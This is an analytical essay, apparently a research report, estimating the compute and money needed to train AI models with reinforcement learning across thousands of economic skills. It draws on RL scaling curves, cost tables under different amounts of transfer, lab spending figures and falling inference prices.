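Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, more thinking is often a better use of compute than more RL. But RL also lets a model do some tasks that it would previously have failed however long it thought, and for those we can't calculate how much extra thinking would match the training. These tasks matter most to the proposal, because a developer adds a new skill to the gym when the model lacks it.

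### Curves with a ceiling

The comparison that Epoch AI cites comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how a model's pass rate R rises with RL compute C, and fitted this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The pass rate is then 40% after 1,000 hours and 56% after 9,000. Continuing to 99,000 hours adds less than 4 points.

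Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the second half. Many popular refinements to the training method changed only how fast the model approached the ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% for one method, and longer rollouts also raised it. A much larger model surpassed the original with a sixth of the RL compute.

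The ceiling applies to one model and one set of training problems, and Khatri and colleagues measured it mainly on held-out problems from the same set. It resembles the levelling off that the forum proposer expected once a model had solved everything in the gym. When a run nears its ceiling, money is probably better spent on new tasks or a larger model than on more training on the same problems.

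Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether such curves also predict performance on other kinds of task. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-weight model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some coding. After 200 steps, they fitted both this curve and a simpler one with no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two curves fitted about equally well. When training continued to step 350, the mathematics copy stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the mixed copy began to level off.

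Predictions for mathematics stayed accurate up to almost twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. A developer can therefore forecast fairly well how more RL will affect the trained skill, but not how it will affect skills that have to come from transfer.

### How much of the budget goes to RL

A developer also has to divide its compute between pretraining and RL. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, which requires little enough compute to allow many complete training runs. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them with RL on puzzles. Models with more pretraining performed better at the start of RL and improved faster during it. The best share for RL grew with total compute, from about 20% for a model of 50 million weights to 28% for one of 680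 million.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) reaches a partly different result. In its calculations, the best share of compute for RL first rises with the budget and then falls, and pretraining always gets the largest share. Neither result supports replacing pretraining with training in a gym, and neither comes from a model of commercial size.

The amount of compute used after pretraining, relative to pretraining, varies widely between models. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for R1-Zero, 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much compute for all training after pretraining as for pretraining. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro below 5%, and thought that Gemini 3 used more but still little compared with other laboratories' models.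 Ord reads a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 as showing about equal compute for RL and pretraining. All of these models date from 2025. Figures for the leading models of late 2026 are harder to find because companies treat such details as confidential.

### Six thousand years of tasks

Barnett and colleagues estimated that RL on the scale of the largest pretraining runs would need roughly 10,000 years of tasks. They started from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person almost six years of nonstop work. Barnett and colleagues put R1's RL compute at 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a thousand times larger, so it would need about 6,000 years of tasks, which they rounded up to 10,000. The estimate assumes that future runs make as many attempts at each problem as DeepSeek did and repeat the problems as often.

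The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. In the example with 100 billion active weights, each task took 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the larger run would use about 23 million tasks. If each task would take a person eight hours, that is about 21,000 years of work. A model with ten times as many active weights would use ten times the compute per task, so the same total compute would cover a tenth as many tasks, or about 2,100 years of work.

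The figure for DeepSeek-R1 may also be too high. At 10¹⁸ useful FLOP per GPU-hour, R1-Zero's 100,000 GPU-hours come to 10²³ FLOP, a sixth of what Barnett and colleagues assume for R1. If R1 used a similar amount of compute, the larger run would need about 36,000 years of tasks.

These are also years without sleep or weekends. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, the original 6,000 years would be about 26,000.

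## The total cost under different amounts of transfer

Whether developers can afford the proposal depends more on how many tasks they have to train on than on the cost of each task, and the number of tasks depends on transfer. An illustrative estimate, based on round numbers rather than measurements, shows how large the effect of transfer is.

Suppose the economy runs on 20,000 skills and a model needs 1,000 tasks to learn each one. The number of skills is close to the 18,838 entries in O*NET's *Task Statements*, a list of job duties in the US government's occupational database. Suppose also that each task costs $1,000 to make and $2,400 in compute, the sum that Erdil and colleagues calculated for five training runs. Then

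total = skills trained × tasks per skill × (compute per task + cost of making it)

Training on every skill costs 20,000 × 1,000 × $3,400 = $68 billion, of which $48 billion is compute. If training on one skill in ten makes the model good enough at the other nine, the cost falls to $6.8 billion. If one in a hundred is enough, it falls to $680 million.

For a model with 100 billion active weights, one run through all 20 million tasks takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Barnett and colleagues estimated the supply of tasks for a slightly larger run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

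### Changing the assumptions

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Every skill | One in ten | One in a hundred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimate | $68 billion | $6.8 billion | $680 million |
| 100 tasks per skill | $6.8 billion | $680 million | $68 million |
| 10,000 tasks per skill | $680 billion | $68 billion | $6.8 billion |
| $200 to make a task | $52 billion | $5.2 billion | $520 million |
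| $2,000 to make a task | $88 billion | $8.8 billion | $880 million |
| $4,100 of compute per task | $102 billion | $10.2 billion | $1 billion |
| $10,000 of compute per task | $220 billion | $22 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Compute at the cost of renting chips | $25–63 billion | $2.5–6.3 billion | $250–630 million |

The number of tasks per skill is the least certain input. Procgen agents needed up to 10,000 training levels to generalize to new levels of one simple game, but they were trained from scratch. A pretrained model might need far fewer than 1,000 tasks for a skill described in its pretraining data.

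The compute price is also in dispute. The $4,100 is the earlier estimate for the longer rollouts of December 2026. The $10,000 is ten times the top of ryan_greenblatt's range of $10 to $1,000 per task. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called that range 10 to 100 times too low.

The last row uses a formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*:

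cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assume that RL training achieves 5–20% of a chip's peak speed (its utilisation), that this peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. One run through every skill then costs between $1.1 billion and $8.6 billion. An appendix to their article uses a lower utilisation of 1–10%, which would raise both figures. At the $15 token price, the same run costs $9.6 billion.

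The count of 20,000 skills could be too high or too low. O*NET links each duty to a single occupation, so similar duties in two occupations count twice. But one duty may involve several skills, and Patel would add all the small skills specific to a single company.

The formula also assumes that a program can grade every skill. A skill that no program can grade can't be trained directly, however large the budget, so the model can learn it only through transfer.

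### Partial transfer

Training on one skill in ten is enough only if the model becomes good at the other nine without any practice. A positive transfer ratio (the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained ones) doesn't guarantee that. The ratio in Xi and colleagues' experiments was about 0.08, which is too low for a developer to skip nine skills, although each of those models trained in only one environment.

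Transfer can also save money by making each skill quicker to learn. Suppose a developer trains fully on 2,000 skills, and the model then needs 100 tasks instead of 1,000 to learn each of the remaining 18,000. The two groups take 2 million and 1.8 million tasks, which cost $12.9 billion in total. The developer keeps most of the saving from skipping the 18,000 skills, although every skill still needs some training. This case seems more realistic than one where each skill is either fully trained or skipped, since XLand's agents learned new games much faster after broad training than agents that started from scratch.

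The skills that get full training should be as different as possible, which could make their environments expensive. Building a separate replica of a complex program for every skill, at $300,000 each, would add $6 billion to the full bill and $600 million to the one-in-ten version. This is about 9% in both cases, so it doesn't change the comparison much.

### What laboratories can afford

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). At that rate, close to $40 billion a year, the full $68 billion equals about 20 months of the company's compute spending. The one-in-ten bill equals two months and the one-in-a-hundred bill about six days. This spending also covers the chips that serve customers, so less is available for research.

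Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for compute in 2026 at about $50 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's total operating expenses were $17.5 billion that quarter and that the company has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Either company would therefore struggle to pay for training on every skill in a single year, but not over several.

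Budgets this large are new. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, less than even the one-in-ten cost. Smaller companies still can't afford that. Denain and Wu report that, over roughly the following year, two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research compute, so neither could have covered $680 million from that budget.

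### The search over designs

The forum proposer also wanted an automated search over model designs. If all 100 candidates in one round of the search need full training, that round would cost $4.8 trillion. This assumes that the candidates share one set of tasks, so only the compute cost repeats. With a separate set of tasks for each candidate, the total would be $6.8 trillion.

Small trials would cut this drastically. Suppose the developer gives each of 100 candidates 1% of the full training, gives the best ten 10%, and trains only the winner completely. Each stage uses as much compute as one full training, so the whole search uses three times as much compute as training a single candidate, instead of 100 times. With every skill included, the search would cost $164 billion.

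The best small model may not become the best large one. In FLAN, instruction tuning helped the large model with untrained types of task but hurt the small models, so a search that rewarded transfer and ran its trials on small models would have rejected the method.

The proposer meant to save compute by reusing trained parts. If a new design can reuse components that account for 90% of the training, the developer only has to do the other 10%, so 100 candidates take as much compute as ten trained from scratch. SIMA 2 similarly started from Gemini instead of learning language and vision from scratch. But old components fit some new designs better than others, so reuse biases the search towards designs similar to those selected in the last round.

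A search could still be worth the money if it found a design that transfers well. Suppose existing designs need training on every skill, at $68 billion, and a better one would need only one in ten. Making the smaller set of tasks costs $2 billion, and training one candidate on it costs $4.8 billion. The search saves money if it and the final training together use less than about 14 times the compute of training one candidate. The three-stage search is well within that limit, at $16.4 billion. Nobody knows whether such a design exists, though, and the developer would have to pay for the search to find out.

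### Experiments already outweigh the final run

Laboratories already pay for a kind of search, which people mostly direct. Before the final run, they try out ideas at different scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

So total research compute was about four to ten times the compute used in the final runs. The illustrative estimate already includes some of this research compute, because Erdil and colleagues count research runs among the five uses of each task. If one of the five uses is the final run, the final run's share of compute is 20%, close to MiniMax's. At OpenAI's share, compute for every skill would cost $100 billion instead of $48 billion.

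Denain and Wu cover only three companies, and their estimates have wide margins of error. They also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. They suggest that a company behind the leaders could skip much of the exploration by copying what works. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

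### Evolution as an upper bound

Evolution used more compute than any other search over designs on record, because every animal was a new candidate that had to live before selection could act on it. In the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that all animals' nervous systems, from the first neurons to human beings, had performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This was the largest of the report's several comparisons, and it is 200 trillion times the compute of the illustrative run through 20,000 skills. At $2 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, Anthropic's whole compute budget would buy about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year.

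This is a very loose upper bound, because evolution wasn't directed at intelligence and couldn't adjust a brain's connections directly the way a training program adjusts weights. But the figure leaves out the compute needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, which a literal rerun would require. Cotra gave the comparison only 10% of the weight in the forecast. In a 2022 update, Cotra moved the forecast's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because training on short tasks, which takes less compute, now seemed more likely to be enough. The update did not re-estimate evolution's computation.

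### Paying for every use

A trained skill also costs money each time someone uses it. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% score on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games cost $18,817. If that covers one run of each of the 55 games, Astra cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they finished.

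Astra was therefore around 20 to 27 times as expensive as a person. This slightly overstates Astra's relative cost, because Astra finished every game and many of the people didn't. An employer who needed a particular game finished might have to pay several people to try.

More reasoning sometimes lowered the total cost. With the standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning turned off and $26,098 at the highest reasoning setting, where it also scored much better. Understanding a game reduces the number of moves needed, and each avoided move saves the cost of processing another screen.

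The cost of using a model affects how much training is worth paying for. Under the starting assumptions, training one skill costs $3.4 million. If a model without that training can still do the job but needs an extra $10 of inference compute each time, training saves money only after 340,000 jobs. A common skill like processing invoices would reach that number quickly. For a rare skill, zero-shot work is cheaper overall, even though it is slower and costs more per job, so a developer might sensibly leave thousands of rare skills untrained.

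### Falling prices

These costs fall quickly for any fixed level of ability. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's September summary of its price research, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 a question.

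The rate at which prices fall varies with the subject and with how long ago a score was first reached. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. They fell 75-fold a year when a score had just been reached, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

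If prices fall 7- to 10-fold a year, Astra's $342 per game would drop below the human players' $12.78 in about a year and a half. Ordinary work may get cheaper more slowly. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that such work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected their cost to fall much more slowly.

Cheaper compute would also reduce the total cost, but only the part spent on training. If the $2,400 per task fell 13-fold in a year, training a model of the same ability on every skill would cost $23.7 billion, including the cost of making the tasks. After a second such year it would cost $20.3 billion, nearly all of it for making the tasks. To reduce the cost much further, developers would have to make tasks more cheaply or need fewer of them. They may see none of the savings from cheaper compute if they keep training their newest and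 most expensive models, as laboratories have done so far.
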